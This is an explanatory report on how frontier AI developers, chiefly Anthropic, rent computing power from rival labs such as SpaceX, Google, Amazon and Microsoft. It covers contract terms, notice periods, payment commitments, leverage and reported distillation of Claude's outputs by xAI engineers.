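# When frontier AI labs depend on rival labs for their computing power

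## How AI developers rent computing power from one another

Several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models own few of the computers those models need, so they rent them, often from a company that sells a competing model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, which all have their own AI models. SpaceX, a rocket company, acquired the AI developer xAI in February 2026. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, rents from Microsoft. Google owns an enormous stock of AI chips but has still agreed to rent more from SpaceX.

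According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are better placed because their parent companies own vast numbers of chips, although the parents also need those chips for other things. The industry calls this computing power "compute". Here, a supplier is a company that rents out compute and also builds competing models, and a customer lab is a developer that uses a supplier's machines.

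### What a lab rents

A lab needs computing power to train models and to serve them. During training, machines work through a vast body of data and gradually adjust the numbers that make up the model. Serving, also called inference, runs the finished model each time a user sends a request. Unlike serving, training can wait for a quiet hour. Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours to save money, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

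Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and training. Anthropic devotes a much larger share of its spending to research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for future models and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) takes these figures from the company's prospectus, or S-1, which companies file with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. A lab that lost part of its rented capacity would have to choose between turning away paying users and delaying its next model.

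Both jobs run on accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations side by side. The most familiar are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which many cloud companies buy and rent out. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon designs one called Trainium, so a lab that builds on either relies on a competitor's technology as well as its data centers. Anthropic uses all three kinds and has written software that assigns each piece of work to a suitable chip across cloud companies, which reduces its dependence on any single supplier. That software took "years of significant investment to build", according to the prospectus described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A lab without similar software would presumably be slow to move from one supplier's chips to another's.

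Under a cloud contract, the supplier provides the chips, building and electricity and keeps everything running, while the customer lab uses the machines over a network. The parties measure capacity in chips or in electrical power. When Anthropic announced its first agreement with SpaceX, it gave the capacity as more than 300 megawatts, or over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By comparison, all the machines OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 drew about 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI equates to the power used by roughly 1.5 million American homes.

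Many of these contracts include a take-or-pay commitment, a promise to pay for capacity whether or not the customer uses it. Suppliers have reason to want one because they must spend heavily on buildings and chips before any rent comes in. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future cloud capacity, and Herrera and Kahn report that it owes much of this regardless of use. But many of Anthropic's own customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

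A termination right lets a party end an agreement early, usually after a stated notice period. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus that either it or Anthropic could end their agreements on 90 days' notice, in a passage quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, worked out from the filings that the companies later moved the earliest date for giving notice to January 2027. Other termination rights depend on an event. Google could leave its contract with SpaceX if the promised Nvidia chips were not available by 30 September 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). These clauses deserve more attention than the headline length of a deal, because a three-year contract that either company can end on 90 days' notice commits them for only about three months at a time once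 any initial lock-in ends.

### Why labs rent

The most obvious reason AI developers rent computing power from one another is that a lab that needs it immediately has to use a data centre that already exists. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that building and reserving a data centre takes one to two years. xAI opened the first part of its Colossus complex in Memphis in 122 days in 2024 by converting an existing factory (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business*), but that looks like an exception. The software writer Alderson (2026) argues in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that data-centre projects across the industry are running late, and that SpaceX's speed gives it an advantage over the established cloud companies.

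Demand is also very hard to forecast, and guessing too high is much worse than guessing too low. In February, Amodei gave an example based on Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing tenfold each year. If that continued, the company might take in $1 trillion a year by the time a new data centre opened, and could in theory commit a similar sum to compute. If it did and revenue came to $800 billion, a fifth less than expected, Amodei said nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Buying too little only sends some customers to a competitor, and Amodei had signalled that he preferred that risk.

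Anthropic therefore planned cautiously, which proved to be a mistake in early 2026. The company had prepared for tenfold growth in a year, Amodei told a developer conference in May, according to VentureBeat. "And yet we saw 80x," he said. That figure covers revenue and usage, and it is the growth a full year would bring at the first quarter's pace, not growth that Anthropic had already achieved. At that pace, demand roughly tripled in three months, a rise of about 200%, while Anthropic had prepared for a rise of about 80%. The company's revenue announcements, collected in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, are consistent with this. Annualised revenue went from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by 6 April.

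The 2026 acceleration in the labs' revenue growth also surprised outsiders. Growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, and analysts at Epoch AI who compared the labs' revenue with that pattern called the acceleration "simply astonishing".

Anthropic could not easily buy more computing power, because other companies wanted the same machines. Its paying customers ran into usage limits and outages. For a time, Anthropic counted usage during the American morning more heavily against subscribers' limits, and OpenAI responded by saying it would double its own limits. The largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, but Axios judged that even this would not fully meet demand.

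SpaceX, by contrast, had machines to spare. Its model, Grok, had never attracted enough users to fill the first Colossus data centre, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook explained in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Axios also relayed a report that the company was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though it was unclear how much of this was due to weak demand and how much to inefficient use. SpaceX gave up little by renting to a competitor because its own product was doing poorly. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that, as a result of the deal, the company was doubling the five-hour limits on its coding tool, Claude Code, for paid plans and dropping the peak-hour reductions for individual subscribers, effective the same day.

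Renting does not solve the forecasting problem by itself. A long take-or-pay contract leaves the customer lab with much the same risk as buying the machines would. A short notice period moves that risk to the supplier, but it also lets the supplier end the contract at short notice. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that SpaceX's contracts let it take its machines back if it suddenly needs them for Grok, and let customers leave if they find something cheaper.

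Labs that can afford it are looking for ways to stop renting from rivals. Around the end of September 2026, Anthropic began signing agreements to buy and lease its own data centres, partly to depend less on competitors. Under this programme, called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will still find the sites and power and manage the buildings.

### Who supplies whom

The table lists the main arrangements between companies that compete in AI models. It gives the month in which the companies announced or disclosed each agreement, where known.

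| Supplier | Customer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | ongoing in September 2026 |
| Microsoft, with Nvidia | Anthropic | November 2025 |
| Google, with Broadcom | Anthropic | April 2026 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | April 2026 |
| SpaceX | Anthropic | May 2026 |
| SpaceX | Google | June 2026 |

Meta may also become a supplier. In July 2026, it was in talks to lease computing capacity to Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026).

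The public record of these relationships is patchy. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with everything its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the US regulator during the year. It found eighteen relationships, but the two parties named each other in only four of them (Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX). SpaceX lists Anthropic in its quarterly report as "Customer B". Alphabet, Google's parent company, refers to "a private company". Outsiders often have to rely on one party's account or an executive's remarks on stage.

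### How close the rivalry is

Google and SpaceX both build frontier models, which are meant to match the most capable in existence, but they are not equally strong competitors. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind could use computing power equal to about 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a wide margin of error. It puts Anthropic at about 1.2 million and SpaceX's AI division at about 600,000.

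SpaceX was training a new model, Grok 5, at its second Colossus site while renting capacity at both sites to Anthropic, and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes its models as competitors to Claude. Alderson still sees a serious retreat from the frontier, because a direct competitor now uses machines intended for Grok. If Alderson is right, SpaceX has less to gain from Anthropic's misfortunes than Google does, at least until Grok recovers.

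Amazon and Microsoft also have their own models, but they make money from their customers' models as well. Businesses can buy access to Claude through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure, according to an Anthropic funding statement published by GIC, a Singaporean investor in the company. Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies may devote up to about 5% of the world's AI compute to serving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have also invested heavily in Anthropic and use its products themselves. A supplier with that many interests in a lab would suffer some of the damage if it harmed the lab. Google resells Claude and holds a stake in Anthropic, but its own Gemini models compete directly with Claude.

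Anthropic has told investors that these three suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete. Companies list possible risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning reflects what Anthropic's lawyers thought possible and is not evidence that any supplier has done either thing.

Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are companies that mainly rent out AI chips and do not sell a rival to Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic has deals with both, and with a third, Nscale. A neocloud can hurt a customer lab by delivering late, raising its prices or going bankrupt, but it does not gain users when the lab loses them. If a danger would be just as great when renting from CoreWeave, then it comes from renting and has little to do with rivalry.

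### What to ask of each arrangement

Leverage is the ability to change another party's decisions by threatening to withhold, reprice or delay something it needs. A supplier's leverage over a customer lab depends largely on how the notice period compares with the time the lab would need to find other machines. A new data centre takes a year or two to build, so a lab given ninety days' notice would depend on another supplier having capacity to rent.

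The customer can also have leverage. Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). The larger cloud companies depend far less on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's commitments, divided into yearly amounts, equal about 4% of Alphabet's total revenue, 2% of Microsoft's and 1.5% of Amazon's.

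A lab that supplies computing power to a rival learns at least how much capacity the rival has ordered and when it wants it, and a large order may reveal something about the rival's plans. The customer lab learns how quickly the supplier can build capacity and how much of it is idle.

Renting computing power from a rival may also affect either company's safety decisions. A lab that pauses training, internal use or release of a model for safety reasons would still owe payments under a take-or-pay contract, which charges for capacity whether or not it is used. A supplier may refuse to host work that it considers dangerous, or may give that reason when it mainly wants to hold back a competitor. Evidence that one company has leverage over another does not establish that safety decisions change, because a supplier can use a threat only to get a better price.

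## Anthropic in SpaceX's data centres

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the older of SpaceX's two AI data centres. Earlier in the year, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". He then spent time with Anthropic's team and said that "no one set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Within six months, the companies had agreed on payments that could make up about half of SpaceX's revenue.

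### How the deal grew

Anthropic's head of product, Ami Vora, told a developer conference in San Francisco that the company would use all of Colossus 1's capacity, as Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported. Anthropic expected to have access to the site's 220,000-plus GPUs within the month, but it did not publish the price, length or exit terms of the deal.

Those details came two weeks later, in SpaceX's prospectus. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the machines into service. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gave the three-year total in its headline. SpaceX also disclosed that Anthropic was renting at its newer site, Colossus II. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus from early June, put the capacity across both sites at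 about 325,000 GPUs, so roughly 100,000 were presumably at Colossus II. The price works out at about $3,800 per GPU per month.

The contracts then grew much larger. At the end of September, the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's draft filing put the total at up to $84.5 billion (*Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*, 2026). When Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, the total was up to $120.5 billion. According to the passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, the two companies had "entered into and amended several agreements" since May, and Anthropic would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December.

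| Disclosed | By | Monthly payment | Total | Earliest date to give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2026 | Anthropic | not given | not given | not given |
| 20 May | SpaceX | $1.25 billion | nearly $45 billion | any time |
| early June | SpaceX | $1.25 billion | nearly $45 billion | after the first three months |
| 26 October | Anthropic | about $3.1 billion from December | up to $120.5 billion | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

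The new monthly payment is about two and a half times the old one. At June's price per chip, it would pay for about 800,000 GPUs, but newer chips usually cost more to rent, so the real number is probably lower. According to IT之家, Musk planned for SpaceX to have more than a million GPUs running by the end of 2026. Most of those in the second phase would be Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips.

The $120.5 billion is a maximum. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion of it would go unspent if the agreements still ended in May 2029, the original end date. Either the companies moved the end date to later in 2029 or Anthropic included a margin in the figure.

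### Why SpaceX had machines to spare

Weak demand for Grok partly explains why SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic. SpaceX told investors that about 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026, out of about 550 million monthly users across Grok and X. In the first quarter of 2026, its AI division took in $818 million, made an operating loss of about $2.5 billion and spent a further $7.7 billion on equipment and buildings. Anthropic's original rent, $3.75 billion a quarter, was more than four times the division's revenue for that quarter.

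SpaceX had also reportedly run into technical trouble when it tried to use Colossus 1 for Grok. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in step, so a few slow or faulty machines can hold up all the others. Such faults disrupt inference, which is running a trained model for users, less because each request needs only a small group of chips and a fault in one group need not affect the rest. A site that works poorly for training can therefore still be good for inference. Musk said after the announcement that SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus II. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, wrote in May that Anthropic would use the Colossus machines for inference, according to Business Insider's *Anthropic Is Paying SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month for AI Compute* (2026).

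xAI also had staffing problems. InternetUA's *xAI Ілона Маска під підозрами у використанні даних Claude від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of other media reports, described how the pretraining team had shrunk to a handful of people and several co-founders had left. Someone had also accidentally deleted important training data, which may have set the company back by weeks. xAI called the renting a temporary measure.

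The security of Anthropic's tenancy depends partly on which of these explanations matters most. If Colossus 1 is a poor place to train, SpaceX has little reason to want it back for that purpose. If Grok lacked users and engineers, SpaceX could need the machines again for a better Grok. SpaceX trains its new models at Colossus II. It told investors that it had enough capacity to meet its obligations to Anthropic and run its own models, but also that the arrangement would let it reallocate the machines to its own projects "if needed in the future".

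### How either company can leave

SpaceX and Musk gave three descriptions of the exit terms in about two weeks. In the first prospectus, the one Willison quoted, SpaceX mentioned only the 90 days' notice. On that reading, Anthropic could have lost all its SpaceX computing power by the end of August.

Musk then wrote on X that the deal was a "180-day lease with 90-day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Read literally, those terms would have kept both companies in the deal for 180 days plus 90 days' notice, until about the end of January 2027.

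In its June amendment, SpaceX added an initial period of three months, after which either company could give 90 days' notice. Together these come to roughly 180 days, which would end in early November 2026. Most likely, Musk's 180 days already included the notice period, and the first prospectus left out the initial three months. If so, Musk was right about the deal's minimum length but described the notice period badly. The difference between a three-year contract and a six-month one was very large for investors, since the longer one was worth $15 billion a year.

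Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it might need the compute back. SpaceX's lawyers gave a similar account in a letter of 1 June to the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose staff had asked whether SpaceX should publish the contracts. US rules require a company to file any contract on which its business substantially depends, even an ordinary commercial one. SpaceX replied that it did not depend on this one, because either party could leave "without adverse contractual consequences" and frontier AI compute was so scarce that other customers would easily take up the machines. The letter is better evidence than a post on X, because a company can get into serious trouble for misleading the SEC. But it also suited SpaceX to stress how easily either company could leave, because that was its argument for keeping the contracts private.

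Anthropic's October prospectus supersedes these earlier versions. There are now two agreements, with initial periods ending in January and March 2027. Neither company can cancel an agreement before its initial period ends. After that, either can cancel with 90 days' notice, as before. SpaceX was vaguer in its August quarterly report, telling investors that it and its customers could give notice after an initial period of "a number of months", which is compatible with Anthropic's dates.

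Because of the later dates, Anthropic can count on having the machines through the winter, and SpaceX can count on the rent while it installs more. It is not clear which company asked for the change.

### What Anthropic would lose if SpaceX gave notice

If SpaceX gave notice on the first possible day under each agreement, the first agreement would end in early April 2027 and the second at the end of May, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Those dates assume that the locked periods end at the start of January and March. If they run to the last day of each month, Anthropic would keep the machines until about 1 May under the first agreement and the end of June under the second. Anthropic's figure of $3.1 billion a month covers both agreements together, so outsiders cannot tell how much capacity Anthropic would lose when each one ended.

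By the end of May, Anthropic would have paid SpaceX at most roughly $30 billion, about a quarter of the headline $120.5 billion. That includes $18.6 billion for the six months from December to May, at the full rate, plus lower payments for the earlier months. Anthropic would pay the rest only if both companies chose to continue.

If Anthropic still used the machines mainly for inference, its customers would be the first to notice if it lost them. Anthropic relaxed its usage limits in May because of the SpaceX deal and would presumably have to tighten them again. But it probably now uses the machines for more than serving customers. Its full monthly rent exceeds the $2.4 billion it spent on serving customers in the whole first half of 2026, so unless those costs have grown enormously, some of the newer machines must be used for research or training.

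Anthropic spends far more on future models than on serving current ones, so it could protect its customers by using some of its research and training machines to serve them and accepting a delay to its next model. Its software for spreading work across different kinds of chip would help, though it would have to move a very large amount of capacity.

Cape Fear Advisors estimated Anthropic's longer-term commitments, mainly to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, at about $45.8 billion for the year to September 2027. A full year with SpaceX at the December rate would cost about $37 billion, more than two-fifths of the combined total. SpaceX's share of the actual computing power would probably be smaller, because short-term capacity costs more.

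Most of the possible replacements for SpaceX's machines would arrive too late. Anthropic has a further $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027. If SpaceX took its machines back in the spring, Anthropic would therefore spend at least several months with much less compute than it had planned for.

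Anthropic would stop paying rent and could spend the money on other machines, but finding them would be harder than paying for them. SpaceX told the SEC that scarcity would let it find new tenants easily, and the same scarcity would make it difficult for Anthropic to find replacements. Much would depend on what SpaceX did with the machines Anthropic had been renting. If it rented them to another AI developer, that developer might need less from other suppliers, and Anthropic could bid for the capacity this freed. If SpaceX used them for Grok, they would no longer be available to rent and would help a competitor.

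Anthropic could also leave. It might do so if it found cheaper machines or its revenue growth slowed, and it would owe nothing beyond the notice period. SpaceX may have asked for the short term, but it is also valuable to Anthropic, whose chief executive worries about going bankrupt from buying too much compute.

### Musk's condition about harming humanity

Musk has also said that SpaceX may reclaim the compute if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. It is unclear whether this is a term of the contract. In its June prospectus, SpaceX summarised the price, the length, the notice period and Anthropic's ownership of its models and data, and mentioned no condition about harm. But the summary is only a few sentences long and SpaceX has not filed the agreements, so such a clause could exist. Musk may have been referring to a term like the one cloud companies commonly use to suspend customers who break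 their acceptable-use rules. He may also have been referring to the ordinary right to end the contract with 90 days' notice.

Neither company has published a definition of harm or named anyone independent to judge it. Without an independent judge, SpaceX would decide, which in practice means Musk, its chief executive and chairman. The company expected him to hold about 82% of the votes after its share sale. His opinion of Anthropic has changed quickly. He had called its AI evil, but later wrote, citing time spent with its staff, that Claude "will probably be good" as long as they "engage in critical self-examination". Anthropic would find it hard to know in advance what would count as a violation. Musk also controls a competing model, so even a sincere finding of harm would look self-interested.

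SpaceX's right to leave over harm to humanity matters less than it sounds, because SpaceX will soon be able to leave without giving any reason. From January and March 2027, it can give notice because Grok needs the chips, another customer has offered more or Musk has changed his mind about Claude.

A harm clause would add something if it worked faster than the ordinary exit. Neither company can use that exit until the locked periods end, so until then a harm clause might be SpaceX's only way out of the deal without Anthropic's consent. After that, a clause that let SpaceX switch off the machines at once would still be much more powerful than 90 days' notice. Three months would give Anthropic time to move its work, ration its users and look for other suppliers, very little of which it could do in an afternoon. How much power Musk's statement gives SpaceX therefore depends on whether the contracts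 contain a right to suspend service immediately, and on what grounds. Whether a competitor should have such a right is a harder question, which arises with every supplier in this position.

### What SpaceX would lose

SpaceX has quickly become dependent on its tenant. "Customer B" supplied 19.5% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 34.5%, or about $5 billion, in the third. Bloomberg's report that Customer B is Anthropic rests on one person familiar with the matter, but the figures are consistent with it. Cape Fear Advisors point out that $5 billion a quarter is about $1.68 billion a month, which is between the $1.25 billion in the June terms and the $3.1 billion due from December. One would expect a figure in that range while SpaceX was still delivering machines.

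According to Stanciuc, Anthropic has thereby overtaken the US government, which had long been SpaceX's main source of income. Anthropic's share of SpaceX's revenue should rise further. At the full rate, Anthropic will pay $9.3 billion a quarter, and SpaceX earned about $9.5 billion from its other customers in the third quarter. If revenue from those customers stayed at that level, Anthropic would provide almost half of the total. That revenue is growing, so Anthropic's share will probably be somewhat lower.

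Renting out computing power has also changed the AI division's finances. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* reported that the division's revenue reached $2.6 billion in the second quarter, almost all of it from renting out GPUs. The division still lost $1.26 billion that quarter, but it made its first profit in the third. Musk has reportedly told staff that renting out computing power may be more profitable than building models, and the division's results so far support this. SpaceX has forecast revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion from AI infrastructure once it has 10 gigawatts in operation, about ten times the capacity its two Colossus sites provided in June.

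SpaceX has a strong reason not to give notice on the first possible day, because it would lose more than $37 billion a year and have to justify that to its lenders and shareholders. Musk has argued that SpaceX is safer than other companies that rent out AI chips because it also has its rocket and Starlink satellite businesses. He says lenders have nearly stopped funding companies without "substantial revenue independent of AI data centers". SpaceX does have such revenue, but his argument weakens as the company earns more from Anthropic.

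SpaceX's answer, which it gave the SEC in June, is that other customers would take the machines. That was plausible when Anthropic was renting about 325,000 GPUs during a severe shortage. It is less certain for capacity that costs $3.1 billion a month, because few companies could pay that much. Google already pays SpaceX about $920 million a month, and would have to increase its payments more than fourfold to replace Anthropic.

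The notice period is the same for both companies, but it favours whichever one has the better alternatives. During a shortage, that is SpaceX, because it can replace Anthropic as a customer more easily than Anthropic can find computing power elsewhere. If new data centres open faster than demand grows, Anthropic could threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowered the price, and SpaceX would be left with expensive chips that lose value every year. Anthropic's position is weakest in the spring and summer of 2027, just after SpaceX first becomes free to leave, and should improve as Anthropic's other capacity arrives, mostly after September 2027.

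Suddenly ending its contracts with Anthropic would cost SpaceX revenue it needs, but Musk could still do it for personal or strategic reasons. He controls SpaceX, so other shareholders could not easily stop him.

### Training on Claude's outputs

The clearest evidence of a conflict of interest between the two companies is xAI's reported use of Claude's answers to train its coding systems, which is unrelated to the data centres. According to InternetUA, several media outlets reported in June 2026 that this had gone on for months. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

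Anthropic had cut off xAI's access to Claude in January, the month before SpaceX acquired xAI. By the same reports, xAI's engineers continued to collect Claude's answers through personal accounts and intermediaries, including a service called Blackbox AI. InternetUA was relaying other outlets' reporting and presented this as an allegation. Musk has acknowledged in court that xAI partly used OpenAI's technology to train Grok, and called this an industry practice. His acknowledgement makes the reports about Claude easier to believe but does not confirm them.

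None of this required access to Anthropic's machines, because anyone who can send questions to Claude can save the answers. xAI could have done the same even if Anthropic had rented all its compute from a neocloud. The reports therefore do not show that SpaceX has misused its position as Anthropic's compute provider, or that hosting Claude would make distillation easier.

They do suggest how much SpaceX's AI division wanted Claude's coding ability. SpaceX is also investing heavily in its own coding products. In April, it made an agreement with Cursor, which makes AI coding software, and the two companies have since signed a merger agreement. SpaceX told investors that data from Cursor's users would improve the training of Grok. Claude Code, one of Anthropic's most important products, was one of the main reasons Anthropic needed the Colossus machines. Anthropic is therefore renting them from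 a company that is trying to build a competing product, and whose engineers had reportedly just been evading a ban on using Claude.

Anthropic signed the lease four months after imposing that ban. Either it thought the contracts and its own security were good enough, or it needed the machines too badly to refuse. SpaceX agreed that Anthropic would keep ownership of its content, models and data. Ownership would help Anthropic in a lawsuit over copied material, but it does not by itself prevent anyone from looking at that material.

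By October, SpaceX was openly relying on Claude. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, reported that SpaceX's Grok Bot would use Anthropic's model, along with other companies' image and music generators. Musk said it would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". Using Claude to answer customers' requests is different from training Grok on Claude's answers, but it means that Anthropic, like SpaceX, has something to withhold. Anthropic could presumably cut off access to Claude much faster than SpaceX could take back its chips under the ordinary exit terms, though losing Claude would hurt Grok Bot far less than losing Colossus would hurt Anthropic.

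## Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Anthropic has promised to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion for computing power over the next ten years, whether or not it uses the machines. It can end these three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them, whereas it can leave its SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The three suppliers also own shares in Anthropic, sell Claude to their cloud customers, use Claude themselves and build competing models. All three therefore gain when Anthropic does well, though Google in particular might also gain if Anthropic did badly.

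### Supplier, investor, customer and competitor

Amazon and Anthropic have worked closely since 2023. In the funding statement that GIC published, Anthropic called Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its "primary cloud provider and training partner". When it announced a larger agreement with Amazon in April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. More than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers. Those customers could choose Amazon's own models instead.

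Google has the same four roles, but its Gemini models compete much more closely with Claude than Amazon's models do. Microsoft became a supplier later. In November 2025 it invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. The minimum purchase in Anthropic's prospectus is now $44.9 billion, so the two companies have presumably enlarged the deal.

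The cloud companies also earn fees for helping to sell Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, reported that Anthropic pays these fees on nearly half of its sales. Anthropic signs its own contracts with the customers who buy Claude through them, so it would keep a direct relationship with those customers if a cloud company started to favour its own model. But a business that switched from Claude to Gemini on Google Cloud would still be Google's customer, and Google would keep the whole price instead of a fee.

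### What Anthropic owes each supplier

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments from the amended prospectus of 2 November. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic can leave each contract.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
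| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

The Google and Amazon contracts include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than the minimum. For example, if it had bought only $90 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $20 billion. The contracts allow some adjustments and exceptions, but a fall in demand for Claude would not by itself release Anthropic from the payments.

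Google's minimum had been $114.5 billion in the prospectus Anthropic published a week earlier. The companies kept amending their agreement through October, so the figure may rise again.

Sean calculated that the three cloud minimums total about $34 billion a year if each is spread evenly over its contract. Anthropic will pay SpaceX slightly more, about $37 billion a year, at the full rate due from December, though it will probably spend more than the minimums on its cloud contracts. Its biggest current payments and its longest commitments are to different companies.

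### Why the published totals differ

News reports have given very different figures for Anthropic's total commitments, mainly because they count different things.

| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $269.4 billion | Rijo | the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft in the October prospectus |
| $276.2 billion | Sean | the same three minimums after Google's rose |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of deals starting in 2026 or 2027, plus an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for later capacity |
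| $895.4 billion | Rijo | purchase commitments and leases signed by early November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | the same kinds of commitment in the amendment of 10 November |

Anthropic left the overall total blank in its October prospectus, so Forlini added two figures it did give. One, $417 billion, covers deals with various suppliers lasting between one and twenty years. Forlini dates these deals to 31 December 2025, which cannot be right for all of them if they include the Google and Amazon contracts, which the companies signed in March and April 2026. The other figure is an estimate for computing power from Google's TPU chips, which Google and other suppliers will deliver between 2028 and 2031.

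*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the missing total appeared in the November amendment. But according to Zinner, Anthropic leaves the estimate for later TPU capacity out of its table of contractual commitments because the final price depends on how much capacity arrives and how Anthropic uses it. If the $900.9 billion also excludes that estimate, adding it would bring the total to between $1.03 trillion and $1.05 trillion.

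An earlier news report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not tell whether that figure covered the same agreements as the minimum in the prospectus, so the two figures may not conflict.

Zinner also warned against treating the sum of all these commitments as money Anthropic must pay whatever happens. Some, such as the SpaceX agreements, can end early, and others depend on suppliers delivering the capacity. The three cloud minimums are among the firmest commitments but make up only about 31% of the $900.9 billion total.

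The timing of the payments matters at least as much as their size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) put the amount due in the year to September 2027 at $70.7 billion. That is slightly more than a year of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, but the company held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it can afford the first year's payments.

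The commitments will be harder to meet after the first year. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of them to come due before the end of 2030. Excluding the first year's payments, the average is about $117 billion a year, well above its current revenue. Amodei has said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times in ten. If that estimate is sound, the company has left itself some room. But Anthropic's growth in early 2026 was far outside what it had expected, so its forecasts could also be badly wrong in the other direction.

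### What a supplier could do without breaking its contract

Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could put their own computing needs first and use what they learn about its business to compete with it. A supplier could favour its own models without drawing attention, because chips are scarce and data centres often open late. A cloud company short of chips has to decide whether its own model or a customer's gets the next batch, and it can blame a delay on the shortage. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned. If Anthropic's capacity at Microsoft also arrived late, outsiders could not easily tell whether Microsoft was favouring its own models. Anthropic could cancel the undelivered capacity, but it would then need to find the machines elsewhere.

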